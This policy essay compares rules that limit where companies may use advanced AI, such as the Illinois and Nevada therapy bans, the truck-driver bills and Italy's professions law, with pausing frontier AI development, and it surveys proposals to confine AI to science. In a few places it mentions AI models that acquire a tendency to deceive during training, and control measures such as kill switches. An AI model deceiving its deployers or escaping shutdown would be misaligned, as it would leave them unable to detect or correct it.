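# Limiting where companies may use advanced AI, compared with pausing its development

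## Two places to intervene: how AI is used and how capable it becomes

Governments that want to limit the harm from advanced artificial intelligence can restrict how companies use it or how capable they make it. A use rule might forbid clinics from offering patients a chatbot in place of a therapist, while a pause would forbid developers from building models more capable than existing ones. Public debate tends to conflate the two. State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain that the media calls such bills "AI legislation" whether they address deepfakes, biased decision software or rogue systems.

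Both kinds of rule concern models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters until it answers questions or writes code well. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One such model can do many unrelated tasks, so one product can serve many industries, whereas a specialist model, such as one that predicts protein structures, works in a single field. Hospitals and call centres increasingly buy the same general-purpose model, so banning the model itself would take it away from both.

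### One model, from the training run to the call centre

A pause would act before a new frontier model exists, whereas a sector-limited rule leaves training alone and allows or forbids the use of AI according to the industry, job or activity. A pause would most likely rely on a training-compute threshold, which is set by the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Those laws attach safety duties to models above the threshold but allow the training to go ahead. A pause could forbid training above such a threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder policy,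 under which governments would authorise developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if they submit to oversight. Pacing is milder still, and slows the arrival of stronger models without a full halt.

A developer's own staff get a finished model first, which is called internal deployment, and some models are never released more widely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that runs a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets. It also describes developers trying hard to automate large parts of AI research, so that today's model helps to design its successor. A rule about securities trading would cover the trading, but a rule about hospitals, banks and call centres would not cover the research automation unless it also listed AI development as a restricted activity. A pause might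 not cover it either if it applied only to large training runs, though it would stop the developer from training any large model that the research led to.

Then the developer sells access to the model. A software firm builds the model into a tool that drafts discharge notes, and a hospital buys the tool. A bank uses the same model to sort loan applications. A call-centre company uses it to answer the phones and lays off half its agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out the EU AI Act's terms for the parties in this chain: the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system.

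A sector-limited rule acts on this last stretch, so it can treat the customers differently. A legislature could welcome the hospital's tool, attach conditions to the bank's and ban the call centre's. A pause in its usual form treats all three alike, letting them keep the model they have but denying them the next one. So a pause does nothing for the call-centre agents who lost their jobs this year, and the hospital that was hoping for a better diagnostic model next year has to wait.

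### The four parts of a sector-limited rule

According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a good regulation specifies what it regulates, which actor is responsible and what triggers the obligations. A sector-limited rule therefore has to state which models it covers, which people or companies it binds and which activity it restricts. It also has to set a default legal status for uses it doesn't list.

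A rule can apply to all AI or only to frontier models, which would require a test for identifying them. Training compute is an unstable test. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ calculations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold meant for a few systems would come to cover many. Developers can also produce small models that inherit much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computation, and these would fall below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other possible tests, including a model's score at finding software vulnerabilities and its number of commercial users, and advises fitting the test to the purpose of the rule. A rule that protects jobs therefore has good reason to cover AI of every size, because a call-centre agent replaced by a cheap two-year-old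 model is out of work just like one replaced by a frontier model.

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the industry into seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms such as app stores, and end users. A sector-limited rule would most naturally target deployers, because a hospital or bank knows what it is using the model for. But there are many deployers, while Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are only five to ten American frontier developers. A government short of inspectors might prefer to regulate the developers instead and require them to refuse customers in prohibited sectors. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that interventions at earlier stages are less precise.

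Drafters can define the restricted activity by occupation (therapist), task (drafting a legal brief), decision (refusing a loan) or outcome (fewer people employed). A rule about outcomes has to separate labour replacement, in which AI does work that a person was or would have been paid to do and fewer people hold the job, from augmentation, in which it helps a worker who stays. Loose wording can make a rule apply far too widely. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to work, credit or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of "decision" was so broad that a company advertising a vacancy on social media could have needed an assessment, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That mistake would only have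 created paperwork, but in a rule that bans the activity outright, the same wording would make the advertisement illegal.

Under a prohibited-use list, every use of AI is lawful except those the law names. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a Brookings report on AI and work, recounts that Illinois took this approach in 2025 when it barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. Illinois call centres can still automate because they aren't on the list. A permitted-use list, by contrast, bans every use it doesn't name. If a statute allowed companies to use frontier models only for drug discovery and diagnosing disease, a hospital could keep its diagnostic system but, strictly, would have to stop using its discharge-note tool. Banks and call centres would also have to switch off any frontier models they use, even though the statute doesn't mention them.

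The choice of default matters so much because legislators are bad at predicting how people will use a general-purpose technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules about use in general on this ground, arguing that any such rule written today builds in today's assumptions about how work should be done. A prohibited-use list leaves unforeseen harmful uses lawful until the legislature catches up, while a permitted-use list delays unforeseen good ones. Someone who thinks the worst harms of AI will come as surprises therefore has reason to favor a permitted-use list, and someone who expects the surprises to be mostly good has reason to oppose it.

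### Measures that leave the use lawful

Many laws that legislators present as protecting workers from AI do not restrict its use. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one such law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026 as part of a package of workplace laws. California employers must already give advance notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures. SB 951 requires them to add information about AI when the technology wholly or substantially causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The call-centre company in the example would have to tell its agents that software was taking over their work, but it could still replace them.

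SB 947, from the same package, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The rule governs how an employer decides on a dismissal, so a manager who reads the files carefully may still dismiss call-center agents because a chatbot now takes their calls. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) briefly mentions the only item in the package that looks like a use limit on professional work, a bar on lawyers handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI.

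Disclosure has a weak early record. In 2025, New York began asking businesses to state on layoff notices whether AI was behind the cuts. No notice cited AI in the following year, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Over the first eleven months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide for which AI was the stated reason, 21 percent of the total. The two counts cover different things, and mass-layoff notices miss smaller cuts, but it would be odd if none of those jobs had been in New York. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of AI disclosures on missing guidance about what counts and whether businesses must answer. Under a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department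 of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would compile the reports for the public. The bill would improve the data but would not prohibit the layoffs.

Other measures would help workers after they lose their jobs. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to pay for retraining, and in October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

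Brookings offers a vocabulary for sorting all this, in four groups:

- *Brakes* slow the automation of work to buy time. The Illinois bans belong here.
- *Steers* change the choices of employers and workers. New York legislators, for example, have proposed taxing companies that replace people or withholding subsidies from them.
- *Buffers* soften the loss, through retraining and unemployment insurance.
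- *Shifts* alter the place of paid work in society, for instance through a shorter working week or a public fund that shares out the wealth AI creates.

A sector-limited rule is therefore one kind of brake. Brookings also counts as brakes the laws that require human judgment when an algorithm helps decide, say, a health insurance claim, though these leave the use of the algorithm lawful. The strictest use limits do not fit the label easily. Brookings defines brakes as measures that slow automation without undermining the technology's development and without necessarily discouraging companies from adopting it, whereas a permitted-use list would stop adoption across most of the economy. A pause fits none of the scheme's four groups, because in all of them Brookings takes the arrival of more capable models as given and considers what to do about work.

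### The older dispute: models, uses or companies

The debate over whether to regulate AI's development or its use is older than the current alarm about jobs. In 2024 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued for regulating high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, because making the developers of general-purpose tools liable would leave only big businesses with large legal teams able to build them. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, cites computers as a precedent: no single law governs how companies build them, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. (Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies and would bear some of the cost of rules on development.) The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment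 Institute, give a more general reason. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, and argue that both benefits and risks arise mainly once people deploy the technology. They point out that factories took decades to get much out of electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that Britain's practice of leaving AI to each sector's regulator works well for some issues, but wants to add mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) likewise treats requirements based on training compute as a complement to rules on use. Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate companies rather than models or uses, starting with those that spend more than a set amount on advanced AI research, such as $1 billion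 a year. Their example against model rules is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that outdid many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have escaped the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. They also argue against relying on use rules, because any tendency a model has to deceive would arise during training, and a hospital or bank using the model would have little hope of detecting it. They prefer the approach American law takes to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm.

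Sector limits, like the rules proposed by advocates of use regulation, apply to how AI is used, but the two approaches share little else. Howard and Perault want rules on use so that development can remain unrestricted and most uses can flourish, with penalties for the harmful ones. A ban on AI therapists, or a list that confines frontier models to medicine, also regulates use but has a far more restrictive purpose, and neither Howard nor Perault argues for such limits.

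This may be part of why use limits have no standard text. A pause has a bill in Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in which Sanders and Casar propose to outlaw superintelligent systems and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Senator Sanders was pressing for such legislation on the Senate floor in December 2026, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. No well-known bill sets out use limits as a complete alternative. The closest proposal is a blog essay, Inverted Passion's *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, which seeks a middle way between a pause and unrestricted development. Governments would measure how general each AI system is and encourage narrow ones that augment people. The essay *Keep The Future Human* similarly describes researchers in science and medicine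 using powerful narrow tools without artificial general intelligence. But both essays would limit what developers build as well as what customers do with it. Rules that apply only to customers are so far piecemeal, and most of those that have become law each protect a single occupation.

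## Barring AI from replacing people in particular jobs

Lawmakers and courts have tried five ways of keeping AI from taking over a job: reserving a service for licensed people, forbidding an institution to replace its staff with software, requiring a human operator, requiring that the work be mainly human, and restricting the dismissal of workers whom AI has replaced. Illinois, Nevada and Italy have enacted rules of this kind. Bills to require a driver in every automated truck keep failing, and the limits on dismissal come from Chinese courts and arbitrators applying a labour law that doesn't mention AI.

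### The five legal forms

States already license therapists, so they can bar AI from replacing them by extending the licensing rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may offer therapy to the public, through internet-based AI or otherwise, unless the services are "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions, or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". They may use it for scheduling, billing and client records, but they need the client's written consent before using it to help with a recorded or transcribed session. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act has been law since 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *HB1806*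 (2025).

Nevada's governor had signed a similar law, AB 406, on 5 June 2025 (Wilson Sonsini, 2025), and it took effect that July. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars public schools from using AI to "perform the functions and duties of a school counselor", psychologist or social worker that relate to pupils' mental health. Companies may not offer an AI system built to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative work. Illinois lets therapists approve treatment plans drafted by AI, but Nevada seems not to. The school rule also depends on a state education department policy on how counsellors may use AI, and in April 2026 the state superintendent sent districts a guidance memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional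 Support Personnel* (Wakefield, 2026).

Both states' laws do more to stop start-ups from selling AI therapists than to stop people from using general-purpose chatbots for therapy. Nevada's product ban covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide care, so it probably doesn't apply when a teenager describes her panic attacks to a chatbot built for everything from homework to code. The exception is if the developer or the chatbot claims that it can provide professional care, which AB 406 forbids separately. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and a developer would surely argue that its chatbot qualifies.

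Legislatures can also restrict employers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* forbids community colleges to use AI "as the sole source of instruction" for a course in place of a faculty member. Teachers may still use AI to augment their courses. According to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the measure on 15 August 2025 over State Representative Paul Jacobs's objection that it was too vague to work. California enacted a similar rule in 2024. The word "sole" makes the Illinois rule very weak as job protection. A college could assign one instructor to twenty sections, have AI lecture and mark in all of them, and still comply as long as the instructor did some of the teaching in each.

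Colorado's House Bill 1286 of 2026 would have barred automated systems from driving commercial vehicles unless someone with a commercial licence was on board to watch the road. This person "intervenes, if necessary, to avoid illegal or unsafe driving", according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence. The bill passed with wide bipartisan support, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, as he had a similar bill the year before. Polis had offered the sponsors a narrower rule for hazardous, oversized or overweight loads, but they could not agree on one, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Gov. Polis vetoes first bills of the Colorado session* (2026).

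Bills in other states have not become law either. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 2286, which would have required a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more on public roads (CARB, *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)*, 2024). A narrower California bill on delivery vehicles passed the Assembly in 2025 but went to the Senate's inactive file that September (LegiScan, *CA AB33*, 2025). Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025, and one stalled in the Alaska Senate in 2026 after passing the House unanimously (Jenkins, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026).

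Regulators, meanwhile, are moving the other way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles now lets companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, and in August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued over the new rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). In Congress, a House committee has advanced a transport funding bill that includes parts of a framework by Vince Fong, a California Republican who wants federal law to override state driver requirements. Aurora, a driverless truck company, already runs its trucks between Dallas and Houston both by day and at night.

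The industry has a reason to fight a driver requirement. Unlike the other rules discussed here, it makes companies add people as they add machines. Jenkins cites a University of Illinois estimate that driverless trucks could cut transport costs by 35 percent, and a company that has to pay a driver in every cab would lose much of that saving.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, applies to the professions in general. Article 13 limits AI to instrumental and supporting tasks, and requires that the intellectual work the client hired the professional to do predominate (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Professionals must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use. Other articles reserve medical decisions for doctors and all decisions on the law, the facts and the evidence for judges.

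*Trust at the core*, written by Italian lawyers and published by MediaLaws, interprets the "prevalence" of human work as a matter of quality: the person must supply the critical judgment and make the final decision. On that reading, an accountant who spends an hour on a report that AI produced overnight could comply if they exercised that judgment during the hour. The paper adds that the law has no direct sanction for failing to inform a client, though the failure may lead to professional discipline. Weak oversight of the AI can also amount to breach of contract. The paper found no equivalent rule in Spain, France, Germany, Finland or Ireland. The closest American rule is California's new ban on lawyers handing core legal work to AI.

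In China, the limit applies after AI has taken over the work. The best-documented dispute involves a man surnamed Zhou, who joined a Hangzhou technology company in November 2022 to check the output of language models. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), models later took over his tasks. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more and won. The company sued and lost, then lost again on appeal in a ruling that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published in April 2026.

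The court had to decide whether AI had caused a "major change in the objective circumstances", which can justify ending a contract under China's Labor Contract Law. It held that AI had not, because the phrase typically covers events such as a relocation or a merger. It also found the pay cut too deep for the new post to count as a reasonable offer. A Beijing arbitration panel had reasoned similarly in a map-data worker's case, finding that the employer had chosen to adopt AI and could not shift the risk of that choice to its employee.

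Neither decision forbids a company to automate. Zhou's employer could have given his work to a model and moved him to a comparable job, and Zhou had sought a larger payment, so the ruling makes this kind of replacement more expensive but does not outlaw it. The court also observed that the company had not cited "business downsizing or operational difficulties" (quoted in WYSU's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026), so a company in real trouble might well have won.

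### When AI counts as having replaced someone

None of the five forms tests directly for labour replacement, that is, for fewer people holding a job because AI does the work. Each looks for a sign that an inspector or a judge can observe, and the signs come apart in awkward cases. Six tests are worth separating:

- *Dismissal*: an employer has ended someone's contract because AI does the work, as in Hangzhou.
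- *Headcount*: the employer has fewer people in the job than before. A tax on companies that replace workers, of the sort New York legislators have proposed, might use this one.
- *Reserved task*: AI performs something that the law reserves to people, as with therapy in Illinois.
- *Staffing*: a course has no teacher, or a truck no driver.
- *Predominance*: AI supplies most of the work or the judgment, as in Italy.
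- *Counterfactual*: without AI, a person would have had the work.

| Test | Ten workers become six as people leave | A new firm never hires anyone | A person signs off work that AI has done | The work moves to a foreign firm that uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | No | No | Only if someone lost a job over it | Doubtful |
| Headcount | Yes | No | Only if staff numbers fall | Yes |
| Reserved task | Only if AI takes over a reserved task | Yes | Depends on whether the law accepts approval | Yes, if it serves customers in the state |
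| Staffing | Yes for trucks, often no for courses | Yes for trucks, no for a private school | Usually no | Yes for trucks on the state's roads |
| Predominance | No | Probably, if it sells professional services | Only if the sign-off is perfunctory | Unclear |
| Counterfactual | Yes | Yes, if anyone can prove it | Yes, if fewer people have the work | Yes |

Suppose four of a call centre's ten agents retire or quit over two years, and the company gives their calls to software. No one has been dismissed, so a rule like the Hangzhou court's never applies. (Zhou's employer could have avoided its lawsuit by waiting for him to leave.) A headcount test would catch the change, but it would also catch a centre that needs fewer agents because it lost a big client, unless officials could establish what caused the drop, which is hard. Similarly, an Illinois clinic that gives its notes and billing to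 AI may find that six therapists can see as many clients as ten did, and the Act permits it both to use AI this way and to employ fewer therapists.

A new firm is an even harder case, because it has no workers to protect. If it sells therapy, the reserved-task test bars it from the start. If it answers phones, only the counterfactual test applies, and an official would have to guess how many agents the firm would have employed without AI, or whether it would have existed at all. Rules on dismissal and headcount burden the existing call centre but not the start-up that takes its customers. When the existing centre then lays people off, it can truthfully say the reason is lost business.

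The laws differ more sharply on whether a person's approval makes AI's work lawful. In Illinois, a therapist may approve a treatment plan drafted by AI, but AI may not counsel clients even with a therapist's approval. Italian lawyers may sign AI drafts if they exercise real judgment, which an outsider would struggle to check. MediaLaws suggests keeping annotated drafts and verified sources as proof. The truck bills require a person for every truck, even if that person only monitors. Without a required ratio of people to machines, a law requiring sign-off would let one professional approve what ten used to write, saving only one of the ten jobs.

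Rules against AI replacement may not cover work that moves abroad. If a company sends its calls from Ohio to human agents in Manila, no definition of *AI* replacement covers the move, even though the Ohio agents lose their jobs. If the foreign supplier uses AI, a headcount test still covers the Ohio employer, unless the rule requires the employer's own software to be the cause. Under the dismissal test, an employer who moves the operation might have a better defence than one who automates it on site, because the Hangzhou court named relocation as a typical ground for ending a contract. For therapy, Illinois avoids the problem by regulating services offered to the public in the state, and Nevada by regulating systems available to people there, wherever the supplier is based.

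To cover all four cases, a legislature would therefore need either one rule on the service and another on the employer, or the counterfactual test, which involves a lot of guesswork. Few legislatures would want to cover all four, though. A lawmaker worried about therapists' incomes would care mainly about job losses, such as a clinic shrinking from ten therapists to six, which would not concern a lawmaker worried about bad therapy.

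### Four reasons to protect a job

The stated purpose of the Illinois therapy Act is to ensure safety and quality by protecting consumers from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI systems. This reasoning applies to jobs in which mistakes do serious harm and customers can't easily judge what they are getting, such as those of therapists, doctors and truck drivers. It doesn't apply to answering phones for a furniture shop.

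The safety argument for these laws holds only as long as AI performs worse than the person it would replace. Both sides of the trucking dispute appeal to safety. California's delivery-vehicle bill warned of "unforeseen errors and failures" in complex algorithms, as quoted in Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles*, while Polis defended his veto in Colorado by pointing out that driver error is the leading cause of accidents. Data on crash rates could settle that disagreement. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that AB 406 could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. If safety were the only reason for these laws, one would expect them to allow AI systems that had proved safe and effective in trials, as drug laws do for medicines.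 The Illinois Act has no such provision. Nevada at least requires its education department to find a way to examine the accuracy and efficacy of the AI that school staff use.

A legislature that wanted to protect workers' incomes would start with different jobs, those employing many people who would struggle to find comparable work. That might put call-centre agents and office clerks well ahead of therapists. The Teamsters make an argument about income when they call driverless trucks an "existential threat to the livelihoods" of their members, and it would apply even if the trucks never crashed. White-collar workers are also more worried about being replaced. In the international survey reported in *What is Work For?* (2026), 40 percent of them thought AI or automation at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.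 Fear is a poor measure of risk, but the pattern matches research on which tasks AI can do. None of the American laws described above protects a large office occupation.

Sponsors often say these laws protect both workers' jobs and the people they serve. Mike Porfirio, the state senator who sponsored the Illinois college bill, said it would "protect the jobs of our teachers, and secure a legitimate education", in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. For now, the same law can serve both aims. If AI came to teach introductory algebra better than most instructors do, the goal of good education would be a reason to repeal the law, while the goal of protecting jobs would be a reason to strengthen it.

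Some people object to using AI for jobs such as childcare, ministry and sitting with the dying, however well it performs, because they think the service's worth lies in a person giving it. This objection probably doesn't always require a ban, since customers who want a human can usually choose one if they know what they are buying and can afford it. Italy's duty to inform clients would be enough for many of them. The case for a ban is stronger where somebody else makes the choice. A pupil in distress, for example, doesn't decide whether the school gives her a counsellor or a chatbot, which is one way to defend Nevada's rule.

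Keeping human skill is the least developed of the four reasons in these laws. Somebody has to be able to notice when AI fails and take over. This reason applies to jobs that require long training and in which failures do serious harm, such as surgery or running a nuclear reactor. It could require keeping fewer people than a rule meant to protect incomes, but those people would have to keep doing the work. A lawyer who only signs briefs written by AI slowly loses the ability to tell a good one from a bad one, and a driver who hasn't steered for months may not be able to take over safely on an icy road. A safety rule that requires only human sign-off may therefore weaken the skill it depends on. Some skills also aren't worth preserving. James Riley of Harvard Business School gives the example of the calculator, which freed people from longhand arithmetic to work on harder problems.

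### Which jobs the public would keep human

Riley and his colleague Simon Friis have run the most detailed survey on the question. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The second rating separates objections to AI's performance from objections on principle, since someone who opposes an AI accountant only because of its performance would accept a better one. Friis and Riley also built a scale from 1 to 7 for moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

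Most of the resistance concerned AI's performance. The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it stood and 58 percent with AI that was better and cheaper. People still opposed automating about 12 percent on moral grounds, according to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Clergy scored highest for repugnance at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86, marriage and family therapists at 5.64, administrative law judges at 5.62 and athletes at 5.52. File clerks scored lowest at 2.17. Prestige doesn't explain the order, since biostatisticians, at 2.54, scored about the same as switchboard operators.

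For the remaining roughly 30 percent of occupations, people neither supported automation by superior AI nor found it repugnant. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a repost of Harvard's article, mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs that better technology alone would not persuade people to automate. When AI would help a worker, 94 percent of respondents favoured using current AI and almost 96 percent favoured using the more advanced kind.

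Some of the laws match these opinions well. Illinois and Nevada protect therapists, Italy reserves judicial decisions for judges, and all three let the protected professionals use AI as an aid. Friis and Riley also list school psychologists, whom Nevada's rule covers, among the jobs that AI is increasingly able to do but that people morally object to giving it. A general ban on replacing workers with AI would have much less support, because people said they would accept the replacement in most occupations once it worked better and cost less.

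The figures should not be read as a list of jobs that the law should close to AI. The abstract gives 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and only about 25 per occupation, so the results for broad groups are more reliable than the rank of any single job. The percentages count occupations, so one with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. People can also decline to support automating a job without wanting to outlaw it, as with the bakers. The survey never asked people about their own jobs. Riley thinks some of the tolerance may fade: "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening."

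Public opinion may be a poor guide to which jobs to protect from AI if the goal is to protect incomes. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ women and White workers. For some other jobs, including cashier, the public already accepts AI doing more than it can. A law that barred AI only from the jobs where the public most opposes it would protect many therapists and judges but leave cashiers and file clerks unprotected.

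## Confining advanced AI to science and medicine

Protecting occupations one at a time leaves most work open to AI. A legislature could instead ban the use of advanced AI in all but a few fields where its help seems most valuable. Science and medicine are the obvious candidates.

Two different rules could confine advanced AI to science and medicine. A permitted-use list would let companies keep building general-purpose models but allow customers to use them only for research and health care. A specialist-only rule would ban the building of general-purpose models and allow only models trained for those fields, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

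Suppose a developer trains the most capable general-purpose model yet and offers it only to cancer researchers. The permitted-use list allows this, but the specialist-only rule forbids it because it bans training such a model at all. Now suppose a call centre keeps answering its phones with last year's general-purpose model. This breaks the permitted-use list, but a specialist-only rule for new models wouldn't affect it.

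A rule that lets companies build only specialist models limits development, much as a pause does. Unlike a pause, it lets some models keep improving, so it works only if a model can become very good at biology without becoming good at everything else. A list of permitted uses doesn't depend on this, because it still allows a general-purpose model to exist. Safety then depends on the developer, and every laboratory with permission to use the model, keeping to the permitted uses.

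### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a detailed plan for steering AI development towards controllable tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) traces the worst dangers to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks such systems could replace people wholesale because people have the same three traits.

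He defines strong autonomy as the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, as a self-driving car does. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, has strong generality, but AlphaFold doesn't. Strong intelligence, which AlphaFold has and GPT-4 lacks, means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

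Aguirre would make the rules stricter as a system acquires more of these properties:

| Properties in which the system is strong | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |

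AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so Google DeepMind could train a successor without asking anyone. A frontier model that writes software for hours on its own would probably need approval before training began. (Above a fixed compute cap, Aguirre would prohibit training until governments agreed to lift the cap.)

Because regulation takes years, he would start with liability. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to the ordinary rules, under which liability depends on fault, by convincing an agency or accredited auditor that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. A system counts as narrow if its developer trained it specifically for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.

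Aguirre's plan would not confine AI to science, since it would allow a narrow model that sorts loan applications as well as one that predicts how proteins fold. On the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, he says he expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if governments adopt his plan, and he thinks some form of universal basic income or assets will probably be necessary.

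He discusses science and medicine because people fear losing advances in those fields. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and should give them powerful tools instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He concedes that cures will take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he thinks waiting is much safer, even if it turns out to be a mistake, because humanity can still build general systems once it knows how to control them, and almost everyone will still get the benefits.

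The last step of Aguirre's argument is too quick, because people who are dying of cancer now won't get the benefits, and there will be a great many of them if the wait lasts for decades. His argument works for someone who thinks that rushing carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, but someone who puts that risk near zero has little reason to accept the delay.

Aguirre's plan is also hard to apply to tools that work together. He would let companies combine narrow or passive parts into a general, highly capable system if people keep strict control of it. To show that they do, the company would have to state the probability of a failure and justify it, ideally with a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, but Aguirre calls the extension to AI "very ambitious". Until it succeeds, approving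 each part separately isn't enough, because a laboratory that links a model for reading papers to one for planning experiments and another for writing code may create a system far more general than any of them.

### Whether a specialist stays narrow

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the optimistic case in a September 2026 blog post. He would ban only work that leads towards AI improving itself, and let companies keep building models for biology, mathematics and materials science. He argues that AI progress is very uneven because a model gets good at whatever its developer buys data and training exercises for. Developers now spend heavily on coding and AI research. If the law blocked that spending, he argues, some of it would move to biology, so a well-targeted pause could speed up medicine in the short run.

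Millidge guesses that a developer who devoted a frontier model's whole computing and data budget to biology would get 10 to 100 times more capability there, but he gives no experiment or calculation to support the figure. He thinks such a model would be very unlikely to become good at AI research on its own, because "transfer learning", in which training on one subject improves performance on another, "is not that powerful". He also accepts that science would eventually be less advanced than it would have been with unrestricted AI.

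The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the opposing view in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, which predates Millidge's post. MIRI is a non-profit that wants an international moratorium on frontier AI because it expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. It argues that some medical problems require general intelligence, so a developer who keeps making a model better at medicine will eventually make it smarter in general. MIRI writes that the "facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", and that a good enough reasoner will start to infer that world.

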